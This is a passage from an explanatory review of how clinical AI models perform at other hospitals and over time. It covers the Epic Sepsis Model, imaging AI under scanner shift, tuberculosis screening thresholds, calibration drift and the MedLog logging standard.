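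A higher sepsis rate doesn't by itself lower the AUROC, so the mix of patients is the more likely cause. But nine hospitals are too few to tell which patient characteristic matters, especially because cancer, multiple illnesses and sepsis tend to be common at the same hospitals.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) combined the published tests of five Epic models, including the first version of the sepsis model. The AUROCs were lower than those Epic had reported. They also varied widely between studies, so the average is a poor guide to how well a model will perform at any particular hospital.

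Comparisons with older scores are also mixed. Epic's director of nursing said in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* (Healthcare IT News) that the model was more sensitive than SIRS, a checklist of signs of inflammation, and flagged 27% fewer patients. A 2023 study described in *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny* (Becker's Hospital Review) found that the model missed a larger share of sepsis cases than SIRS did and raised alerts later. Epic replied that the study didn't reflect its updated model.

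### The second version

Epic released that update in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each built to correct errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can also fit it to data from their own past patients.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had fitted it to local data. To compare the systems, they set each one's threshold at the score that gave 60% sensitivity.

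| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases without a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model performed better than the first at every site and threshold. On the same patients, the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity ranged from 7% to 14%.

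The last row of the table makes the results look worse. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour in hospital if no blood count is available yet, and the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. If Michigan's excluded cases count as missed, sensitivity there falls from 60% to about 42%.

The AUROCs also depend on how many fairly healthy people the test includes. At MetroHealth, half of the encounters lasted less than about five hours, and it's easy to rank someone who goes home from the emergency department below someone with sepsis. In Dutta and colleagues' data, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.89 for all encounters, 68% of which were emergency visits without admission, but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. The 0.75 is probably more relevant to the ward staff who receive the alerts, because they care for the admitted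 patients.

The second version seems to rely less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues (2026) counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by 0.03 at most, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues also report no significant decline before clinicians recognised sepsis, but in their own data, counting only scores from before the first lactate order cut the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75 under the Sepsis-3 definition.

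False alerts remain the main problem. The positive predictive values in the table count an alert as correct if the patient develops sepsis at any later point in the stay. When Wong and colleagues counted a high score as correct only if sepsis followed within 12 hours, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 high scores for each correct one. Many studies judge such models only per patient, for example by each patient's highest score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) criticises most existing studies for not validating the models comprehensively. Silencing repeat alerts for some hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

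Doctors also can't read the score as a percentage risk. At Mass General Brigham, a score of 60 did not mean a 60% chance of sepsis, and the positive predictive value did not exceed 50% at any threshold.

In these studies of the second version, each health system tested a model fitted with data it had supplied, so they are not strictly external validations. They show how the model might perform at a hospital after local fitting, and Wong and colleagues say they can't comment on the model without that fitting. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

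### Good ranking with the wrong risks

The Epic studies mostly concern how well the model ranks patients by risk. In a study of a thyroid cancer model, the ranking transferred almost perfectly to another hospital, but the predicted risks did not. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which predicts which patients' cancer will stop responding to radioactive iodine. The researchers built it at a hospital in Nanjing, China, using only information available before the first treatment, and tested it on 122 patients at another hospital.

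The AUROC was 0.896 on held-out patients in Nanjing and 0.892 at the second hospital. But the calibration slope at the second hospital was 0.304, when it should be 1. With that slope, if the model puts one patient's odds ten times higher than another's, the real odds are only about twice as high. The model also predicted about 29 cases in total, and 18 occurred. Among patients it ranked as high risk, 75% developed resistant cancer in Nanjing and 37% did at the second hospital.

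Differences between the hospitals may explain part of the error. A mutation with a large weight in the model occurred in 24% of patients at the second hospital and 7.5% of those in the training data. Follow-up was also shorter, so some cases may not have appeared yet. The slope is also imprecise because there were only 18 cases.

### Questions that past records can't answer

A study of stored scores can't show what clinicians would have done with the alerts. The alerts might have led them to give the 183 Michigan patients antibiotics sooner, or staff who had already seen dozens of false alerts might have ignored the correct ones. Trials and before-and-after studies can test whether sepsis alerts improve care.

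Past records also miss some of the most important sepsis cases, those that nobody recognised or treated. When researchers apply Sepsis-3 to health records, they require a culture and antibiotics, so they count these patients as not having had sepsis. If the model flagged one of them, the study would record a false alert.

The data in Wong and colleagues' 2021 study end in October 2019, before COVID-19 changed which patients were in hospital and how often sepsis alerts fired. Dutta and colleagues looked for drift and found none, but they had less than six months of data.

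Success at two hospitals doesn't show that a model will work at a third. The four health systems that tested the second version used the same software and the same definition of sepsis, and each had fitted the model to its own patients, yet the threshold for 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught a smaller share of its sepsis cases than Emory did, and it couldn't have worked out how much smaller from Emory's data.

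## Testing imaging AI on other scanners and populations

The hospitals that tested the Epic Sepsis Model all ran the same record software. Imaging AI has a further difficulty, because two scanners can produce visibly different images of the same patient. A hospital can identify some of these differences from the image file, which normally stores the scanner's make and many of its settings, but others are harder to measure.

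| What differs | Effect on the image | Can a hospital measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Changes contrast and texture | Yes, from the image file |
| Acquisition protocol | A lower dose adds noise, and thicker slices blur small objects | Mostly, from the stored settings |
| Reconstruction (turning raw signals into an image) | Smooths or sharpens edges | Mostly, though manufacturers name their settings differently |
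| Stain, in pathology | Changes the colour of the tissue | Partly, by comparing colours across scanned slides |
| Patient positioning | Changes the apparent size and shape of organs | Partly, since the file may record the view but not how well the patient held still |
| Disease spectrum | Early disease leaves fainter signs | Only by checking patients' diagnoses and severity |
| Skin tone | Changes contrast in photographs of skin | Only if staff record it |

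The stored information can also be wrong. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found inconsistent labels for frontal and side views in the chest X-rays of two hospital systems. One emergency department's X-rays also had black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only by looking at the images.

### A pneumonia detector at three hospital systems

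Zech and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested whether neural networks for radiology work at other hospitals. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained pneumonia detectors on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept the Indiana X-rays for external validation. The table gives each detector's AUROC on X-rays that were not used to train it.

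| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The 0.931 in the last row is misleading, although people usually quote the fall from it to 0.815. The same detector scored 0.733 within NIH and 0.805 within Mount Sinai, about the same as the detectors trained at one hospital. The pooled score is higher because it also compares patients from different hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gives an AUROC of 0.861 without using the images.

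Of the three detectors, the one trained on data from both hospitals scored highest in Indiana. This may be due to chance, since only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

The researchers trained a separate network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. A metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image was a strong clue, but the network could identify the hospital system from most regions of the image alone.

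This doesn't prove that the pneumonia detector used the same clues, but a further experiment provides stronger evidence that it did. The researchers assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the detector's AUROC was 0.739 on pooled data from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the detector learned to use the hospital as a shortcut, and its AUROC rose to 0.899 on the pooled data but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

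A pneumonia detector trained at only one hospital could still gain accuracy by recognising the X-ray machine. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable machines from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two departments' X-rays apart every time. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41%, against 33% in the emergency department).

Part of the difference in pneumonia rates came from the labels. Mount Sinai's labels counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than at the other two. Most of its X-rays also came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. The study can't separate these causes. Its detectors were research models from 2018, so their scores are weak evidence about products on sale now. But a developer who pools data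 from several hospitals today can still make the same mistake.

### Newer models on other scanners

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested PathGen-CLIP, a research model. It compares an image of tissue with two written descriptions, one of tumour and one of normal tissue, and turns the similarities into a probability of tumour. The images came from Camelyon17, a public collection from five hospitals with different scanners and staining. The model's developers had not trained it on this collection.

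The first three hospitals shared a type of scanner and served as the reference. At the fourth, which used another manufacturer's scanner, the AUROC was about 0.25 lower than the reference. At the fifth, which used a third type of scanner, it was 0.03 to 0.06 higher. Half of the images at each hospital showed tumour, so a difference in prevalence can't explain the result.

The model transferred well to the fifth hospital, even though the images there were, by one measure, further from the reference images than those at the fourth. They differed from the reference about 270 times as much as samples from the reference hospitals differed among themselves, compared with about 130 times at the fourth hospital. At the fourth hospital, the predicted probabilities for tumour and normal tissue both moved towards 50% and overlapped, but at the fifth they stayed well apart. The differences in the fifth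 hospital's images therefore had little to do with how the model recognised tumour.

It is unclear why the fourth scanner did harm and the fifth didn't, because the staining also differed. Guan and Zhou repeated the comparison on 20 batches of images from each hospital and got consistent results, so the difference isn't a sampling accident. But because all the batches came from the same two hospitals, the results can't show how often a new scanner does harm.

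The reason for good transfer is clearer in the pneumonia study. The detector that scored 0.739 on pooled data and 0.732 in Indiana was trained on data in which knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, so it had not learned to use the hospital as a shortcut. The Indiana score is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.645 to 0.819.

Changing a scanner's settings can be enough to make imaging AI less accurate, even without a new scanner. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Soliman, 2026) proposes a way for community hospitals, which often lack imaging physicists, to check software that finds lung nodules in CT scans. Soliman took 21 public scans with 126 nodules, altered the images to imitate other settings, and ran a freely available model on each version.

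| Version of the scans | Nodules found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57 | 45.2% |
| Noise equivalent to half the dose | 53 | 42.1% |
| Noise equivalent to a quarter of the dose | 52 | 41.3% |
| 3 mm slices | 52 | 41.3% |
| 5 mm slices | 33 | 26.2% |

Thick slices reduced performance the most because each slice averages the tissue within it, so a small nodule blends into the surrounding lung. Random noise leaves the nodule's shape largely intact. Comparing the scan versions is fairly informative because the patients and the software stay the same.

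The 45.2% figure is much less reliable. The model was trained on LUNA16, a subset of the collection that supplied the test scans, so this was not a true external validation. A model might be expected to do well on such familiar scans, so the low figure may partly reflect how Soliman set the model up. His pilot also included no scans from a community hospital. A hospital could still learn from the pilot to check whether its own slice thickness matches the one the vendor tested.

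### Tuberculosis thresholds in different countries

Some of the best evidence on how well imaging AI transfers between countries comes from software that looks for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays, because many programmes use the same commercial products. The software produces a score, and people who score above a threshold give a sputum sample for a laboratory test. The World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended such software since 2021. After a call for submissions in 2024, it approved six products, according to *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB*, relayed by the European AIDS Treatment Group.

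*Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 products on X-rays of 774 people in South Africa, 258 of whom had tuberculosis. The best product, Lunit, had an AUROC of 0.90. At 90% sensitivity, its specificity was 68%, close to WHO's target of 70%.

The thresholds transferred much less well. An earlier evaluation in Bangladesh had reported that a product called CAD4TB reached 90% sensitivity at a threshold of 50 on its scale of 0 to 100. In South Africa, the same version caught only 64% of cases at that threshold. To catch 90%, the threshold had to be lowered to 3, which gave a specificity of 56%.

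Thresholds from a 2021 evaluation in Vietnam also missed more cases in South Africa, again with the same software versions:

| Product | Threshold | Sensitivity in the Vietnamese evaluation | Sensitivity in South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| qXR | 0.441 | Above 95% | 83% |
| CAD4TB | 46 | Above 95% | 66% |
| InferRead | 0.538 | Above 95% | 76% |

One reason is that the score rises with the visible signs of disease and isn't a probability of tuberculosis. Populations differ in how visible those signs are. In the South African survey, 57% of the people with tuberculosis had no symptoms. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond overall accuracy* that tuberculosis without symptoms may be harder to see on an X-ray, as may some tuberculosis in people with HIV. A fixed threshold therefore misses more cases where hard-to-see disease is common.

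People without active tuberculosis also differ between populations. Past tuberculosis leaves scars that raise qXR's score. At a threshold of 0.5, its specificity in South Africa was 87% among people who had never had tuberculosis and 37% among those who had. Using a higher threshold for people with past tuberculosis only partly solves this. When separate thresholds gave both groups a sensitivity of 90%, specificity was 66% among people who had never had tuberculosis and 33% among those who had, because the software distinguishes active tuberculosis less accurately in scarred lungs.

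Measured specificity also depends on who is tested. Everyone in the South African sample had symptoms or an X-ray that a doctor had called abnormal. In *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) instead offered X-rays to people in Uganda whether or not they had symptoms, and screened 52,835 of them with a slightly later version of qXR.

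In the Ugandan study, qXR had an estimated sensitivity of 79% and specificity of 95% at the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised sensitivity to 90% and reduced specificity to 84%. In South Africa, qXR's specificity was only 62% at the same sensitivity. Much of the gap in specificity is probably because the Ugandan study included many people with clear lungs, who are easy to classify correctly.

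In Uganda, 17% of the people screened scored at least 0.1 and only 5% scored at least 0.5, so a programme using the lower threshold would have to test about three times as many people to find the extra cases.

The Ugandan sensitivities also depend on the researchers' assumption that 0.1% of people who scored below 0.1, whose sputum nobody tested, would have tested positive. If the true figure were 0.3%, sensitivity would be 66% at the manufacturer's threshold and 75% at the lower one.

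WHO therefore advises against using one threshold everywhere. It recommends that each programme choose a target sensitivity and find the threshold that achieves it locally, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026). Finding that threshold requires a research study with laboratory results, which many programmes can't afford.

*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper way to set a threshold, used by a programme in Manila. The programme's radiologists had been sending 35% of people for a sputum test. The team ran CAD4TB on 641 earlier X-rays and found that a threshold of about 27 would refer the same share, but started at 25 to miss fewer cases. After two weeks, the software was referring more people than the laboratory could handle, so the team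 raised the threshold to 28 and later to 32.

Matching the referral rate keeps the laboratory's workload under control, but it doesn't show what share of cases the software misses. A threshold of 32 would have caught between 64% and 81% of cases in South Africa, and the figure for Manila could be higher or lower. The programme had some protection against missed cases because it also tested people with symptoms, whatever their score.

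### Differences by sex, age and ethnicity

The Ugandan study is large enough to show how the meaning of a score varies within one population. Tuberculosis was about four times as common among the men screened as among the women. Older people had it about as often as younger ones but were nearly three times as likely to have an abnormal X-ray, probably because of other lung conditions. The same score therefore implied different risks. A 2% chance of a positive sputum test corresponded to these scores:

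| | Aged 15–39 | Aged 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Women | 0.52 | 0.89 |

Sung and colleagues used these four scores as separate thresholds and compared them with a single threshold of 0.65, which had the same specificity. Sensitivity rose from 75.0% to 76.9%, a small gain with weak statistical evidence (p = 0.046). When they based the thresholds on a 1% chance, the gain was similar but no longer statistically significant.

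People could also disagree about whether this correction is fair. It gives everyone sent for a test about the same minimum chance of having tuberculosis, which makes good use of scarce tests. But it raises the threshold for older women from 0.65 to 0.89, so the software would miss a larger share of the tuberculosis cases in that group. To get equal sensitivity in every group, a programme would have to choose different thresholds and accept more negative tests.

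The study does not show that the correction would work elsewhere. The researchers chose the thresholds and measured the gain on the same people, which tends to overstate the gain. The thresholds also depend on how common tuberculosis is among local men and women, so another country would have to derive its own.

The general pattern by age seems to recur. In South Africa, 11 of the 12 products ranked people aged 15 to 34 more accurately than those aged 55 and over. Qin and colleagues found no significant difference by sex or HIV status, but only 65 people in their sample had both HIV and tuberculosis, so the study could have missed a real difference.

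They could not compare ethnic groups because their study had not recorded ethnicity. This gap is common. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) examined the evidence for 36 eye-imaging products with regulatory approval in Europe, Australia or the United States. The published studies reported ethnicity for only 21% of their patient groups, and age or sex for about half.

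### Retinopathy screening in Thai clinics

Most of those eye products look for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Such software can rank patients well in many places if the photographs are of adequate quality. Zech and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Ting and colleagues in which networks for eye disease had AUROCs between 0.889 and 0.983 at external sites.

Beede and colleagues studied a retinopathy tool in Thai clinics in 2020 and found that its usefulness depended largely on image quality and internet connections. The tool couldn't grade poor-quality photographs, and it couldn't grade any without a connection, problems that don't appear in an accuracy test on stored, gradable images.

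Ungradable photographs can matter more than a modest loss of accuracy. Suppose a tool catches 90% of cases when it can grade the photographs, but can't do so for one patient in five. If these patients are as likely as the others to have retinopathy and nobody follows them up, the programme catches 72% of cases. If the programme refers them all to a specialist, it misses fewer cases but sends many healthy people on an unnecessary trip.

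Manufacturers have partly responded to this. Ong and colleagues found that at least 21 of the 36 products include an image quality check. This lets staff retake a bad photograph while the patient is still there, though it can't improve the lighting or the camera.

Scotland and Portugal have each had retinopathy software in their national screening programmes for more than ten years. This shows that a programme can supply the photographs and connections the software needs, but it doesn't prove that the software is accurate. Software affected patients' care in only 11 of the 131 studies that Ong and colleagues found, and all 11 concerned retinopathy screening.

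### Which models and images researchers test

A 2022 systematic review by Yu, Mohajer and Eng, which Soliman cites, covered 86 radiology algorithms with a published external validation. Of these, 70 did worse on the external data, and 24% of the 86 did substantially worse. The review could not include algorithms that were never tested externally or whose developers didn't publish a poor result.

Manufacturers also have some control over which of their products researchers can test. Qin and colleagues invited 13 companies to take part in their South African study, and three declined. Two others contacted the researchers and joined. Of the 36 eye products, seven had no published evidence of performance, and researchers independent of the manufacturer carried out fewer than 40% of the studies on the rest.

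Test collections are often more balanced and clear-cut than the cases a hospital sees every day. Half of the Camelyon17 images that Guan and Zhou used show tumour, a far higher share than pathologists see in most slides. Soliman's test included only nodules that at least three of four radiologists had marked, which left out many of the doubtful ones that radiologists may most want the software's help with.

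The manufacturer may also have replaced the product by the time a study appears. The South African evaluation, published in 2024, covered software sold between 2020 and 2023. A new version can change what the score means, so the old threshold may no longer give the same sensitivity. Only 27% of the eye studies reported which version they tested. For the rest, a hospital can't tell whether the published accuracy was measured on the version it is about to buy.

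## Following deployed models over time

A model that works well when a hospital installs it may work less well there two years later. To measure the change, researchers keep the model fixed and compare its predictions with patients' outcomes in each later period. Some use records of patients whose clinicians never saw the predictions, so the model can't have influenced the outcomes. Others follow a system that staff already use. Their results are closer to what a hospital needs to know but harder to interpret, because the predictions may have affected the outcomes.

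### Kidney injury and heart surgery

In 2017, Davis and colleagues published a study of seven models that predict which patients will develop acute kidney injury in hospital. They built the models from admissions to US Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions up to 2012. The methods included logistic regression, neural networks and random forests, which combine many decision trees. According to the summary in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, the AUROC stayed at around 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk.

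Kidney injury fell from 7.7% of admissions to 6.2% over the period. By the end, a model that still predicted an average of 7.7% would have overstated the risk by about a quarter. The patients also became older, and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer. Models that treat these as risk factors would have predicted more kidney injury even as it became less common.

*Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar comparison for deaths within 30 days. A thesis covering both outcomes, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, reports that all the methods continued to rank patients well but lost calibration. Random forests and neural networks lost less calibration than the regressions.

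EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, drifted much further. Researchers compared its predictions with the outcomes of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, average predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, so the predicted rate went from 1.4 times the actual rate to 2.7 times. If a hospital had judged its surgeons by comparing deaths with EuroSCORE's predictions, they would have seemed to improve over the decade even if they were only keeping up with other hospitals.

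### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

These models drifted over years, but a hospital's patients can also change within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts that the Epic Sepsis Model generated at hospitals in four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. The researchers used a threshold of 6, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and lined the hospitals up by the date of their first COVID-19 case.

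| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Part of the increase in the share came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which left sicker patients on the wards. Cancellations alone would have raised the share to only 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients), even if none of the patients who stayed away would have had an alert. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than those they replaced, many of them presumably with COVID-19. Two weeks later, the total had reached 1,504 alerts a day. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many.

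The study shows a change in workload but not necessarily a loss of performance, because Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since severe COVID-19 can also cause organ failure. Wong and colleagues point out that even correct alerts might not have helped much, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections.

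### Four systems that nobody changed

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds during that time, so any change in measured accuracy came from the patients, the data or the way staff worked and recorded outcomes.

The study identifies the systems only as A to D. It compares their performance in validation before deployment, in the first six months of use, and in the months after that.

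| System and what it predicts | AUROC before | AUROC, first 6 months | AUROC later | Slope before | Slope, first 6 months | Slope later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C: a diagnosis in specialist outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
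| D: a bad outcome within 30 days, from CT or MR images | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

System A gives ward teams a risk score and a list of the patients whose scores are above a threshold. It made 1.24 million predictions for about 105,000 patients. In the first six months its AUROC fell by only 0.01, which could be chance, but by then its calibration slope had fallen from 1.01 to 0.88 (95% CI 0.82 to 0.94). Monitoring AUROC alone would not have revealed this decline in calibration.

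The calibration slope later fell to 0.71, so when system A predicted that one patient's odds of needing intensive care were ten times as high as another's, the real odds were only about five times as high. The calibration intercept fell from 0.02 to −0.36, which means that patients' real odds were on average about 30% lower than predicted, if Kopanitsa calculated it in the usual way. With a fixed threshold, errors like these can put patients on the list who don't belong there.

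System D is the exception. Its AUROC fell by 0.07, the most of the four systems, and almost half of that drop came in the first six months. Its calibration slope ended at 0.89, the closest to 1. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration tends to fail first, which describes systems A and B well. But a hospital that took this as a rule and stopped checking AUROC would have been slow to notice system D's problem.

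Kopanitsa also looked for changes that accompanied the loss of calibration. The table gives standardised regression coefficients, which put the different changes on a common scale. A more negative coefficient means that the change was more closely associated with a falling calibration slope.

| Change | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
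| How common the outcome was | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Late data | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Which inputs were available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |

Missing inputs and late data mostly tracked the decline better than demographics did. In systems A and B, the inputs that went missing more often were mainly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and forms staff had not yet completed. In system D, the software sometimes failed to extract all the measurements from an image. Such gaps are a practical warning sign because a hospital can see them as soon as the model runs, whereas the confirmed diagnosis for system C took two to eight weeks to arrive.

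The study has important limits. It covers one organisation and has a single author. Other researchers can't easily check it because the systems are anonymous and the data restricted. Kopanitsa also excluded systems that were retrained or had their thresholds changed, so the results don't show how maintained models perform.

The coefficients are associations and don't prove that missing data caused the decline. Missing inputs rose over the same months that calibration fell, and any two things that trend steadily over time will be correlated. A causal link is more plausible because the pooled analysis of all four systems adjusts for time, and because changes in the data tended to come before the loss of accuracy. But an unrecorded change, such as a new way of working on the wards, could still have caused both the missing data and the decline.

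### MedLog and its pilots

Kopanitsa could study missing and late inputs because the organisation had kept data on individual predictions. There is no widely used standard for such records. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose one called MedLog, which creates a record each time a medical AI model runs. The record has nine fields:

| Field | What it holds |
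|---|---|
| Header | Time, server and an identifier for the event |
| Model | The model and its version |
| User | The person or program that ran it |
| Target | The patient, or other subject, that the output is about |
| Inputs | The data the model received, or a pointer to them |
| Internal artifacts | Intermediate steps, such as retrieved documents or uncertainty estimates |
| Outputs | What the model showed to staff or patients |
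| Outcomes | What staff did and what happened to the patient |
| Feedback | Ratings or comments from users |

The software opens the record when the model starts and adds to it later, so failed runs are still recorded and a diagnosis that doctors confirm weeks afterwards can go into the same record. The outcomes field is probably the hardest to fill, because the result may be in another hospital's files and it may be unclear whether the model's advice affected it.

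Noori and colleagues tried MedLog in four places. The most worrying result came from an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, where the BEACON model recalculates each patient's risk of circulatory and respiratory failure every five minutes. The pilot there produced 223,840 records from 212 admissions.

Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, BEACON's average predicted risk was 0.18 when the latest lactate result was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A nurse reassured by the low score would have been misled. Doctors test lactate in patients they are worried about, and BEACON had apparently learned this pattern, so it partly used an old result as a sign that nobody was worried.

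The developers tested for this problem before deployment and found only a minor effect. Their test left out times when lactate or blood pressure measurements were missing, which is when the problem is worst.

The Bern figures come from 72 patients and compare different moments, often in different patients, instead of following one patient's score as it falls. The fault was there from the beginning, so it isn't strictly drift, but it shows how drift could start. If the unit began ordering lactate tests less often, BEACON's scores would probably fall even if the patients were just as ill. This may be one way late data spoiled the calibration of Kopanitsa's systems.

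BEACON may also affect how often doctors order lactate tests. They ordered one in 74% of cases in the four hours after an alarm for circulatory failure, compared with 60% at other times. The alarm may have prompted the test, or the patient's condition may have prompted both the alarm and the test.

Clinicians had complained that alarms were frequent just after admission. In the logs, 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, when doctors are usually at the bedside anyway. The unit stopped sending those alarms to doctors.

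The Mount Sinai health system in New York tracked an Epic model that predicts which patients will miss an appointment. The pilot covered 791,319 patients over eight months in 2025. The model ranked patients poorly even on ordinary days, with an AUROC of 0.646. During severe weather, such as heat waves and flash floods, missed appointments rose by about 5.5 percentage points from a baseline of 18.8%, and the AUROC fell by up to 0.084, to as low as about 0.56.

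The 0.084 loss was for the worst type of weather, so the typical loss was smaller. A wrong prediction here also does less harm than in intensive care, because it leads mainly to overbooking or an unnecessary phone call. Still, the result shows that performance may drop for a few days and then recover, a kind of drift that yearly or even monthly averages can hide.

In the New York logs, the model also consistently underestimated no-shows for evening appointments, predicting that 31.7% of patients would miss them when 58.5% did. These appointments made up only 0.07% of the total, so they hardly affected the overall figures. Women's health accounted for 42% of evening visits and 6% of the rest, so the model may have had few such appointments to learn from.

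In Ho Chi Minh City, a model that estimated the severity of tetanus from a wearable pulse sensor kept raising alerts while patients were recovering. Most of its training data came from studies that had stopped recording around the fifth day in hospital, before recovery began. The pilot had only 15 patients, too few to show how common this problem is, but the gap in the training data is a convincing explanation for the alerts.

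### A new laboratory kit

Noori and colleagues also describe a case at Clalit Health Services, a large Israeli healthcare provider, in which a model's input clearly drifted but its predictions hardly changed. The model uses 48 inputs to predict which patients with chronic illness will need hospital care in the next year, so that nurses can follow them up. One input is the patient's latest result for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged tissue releases into the blood.

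In March 2023, Clalit switched to a new LDH test kit that gave different readings. The distribution of LDH values shifted gradually over the next 18 months, presumably because each patient's old result stayed in the record until their next blood test. Clalit was monitoring the model's inputs and detected the shift in mid-2023.

The researchers measured the new kit's effect by running the model on past data with and without a correction for it. After 18 months, the predicted risk had changed by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1 percentage point for about 1%.

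For about nine patients in ten, the change was at most 0.1 points, which is unlikely to affect whether a nurse follows them up every six months or every two years. This case therefore seems too weak to support Noori and colleagues' claim that small shifts can lead to clinically meaningful errors, though they also note that the same change in a more important input could have done more damage. A hospital can learn from an alarm that an input has changed, but it needs a calculation like Clalit's to find out whether the change matters.

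### Models that stayed stable

Drift doesn't always make a model less useful. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues trained separate models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at each of two German hospitals, one a community hospital and the other a specialist centre for heart disease and diabetes. They trained the six models on data up to 2017 or 2018, then tested them on later years up to 2021.

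No model's AUROC differed significantly between years. For kidney injury at the community hospital, for example, it was 0.898 in 2020 and 0.907 in 2021. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury. Net benefit, which weighs correct alerts against false ones, did not change significantly at the thresholds the researchers cared about. They also found no surge in alerts during COVID-19 like the one at the 24 US hospitals.

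One reason may be that the German researchers removed inputs that usually appear only after a doctor suspects the condition, which should make the models less dependent on doctors' habits. The labels may explain why only some of the models lost calibration. The sepsis and delirium labels came from discharge diagnosis codes, which can change with coding practice, whereas the kidney injury labels came from standard clinical criteria. Neither explanation is proven.

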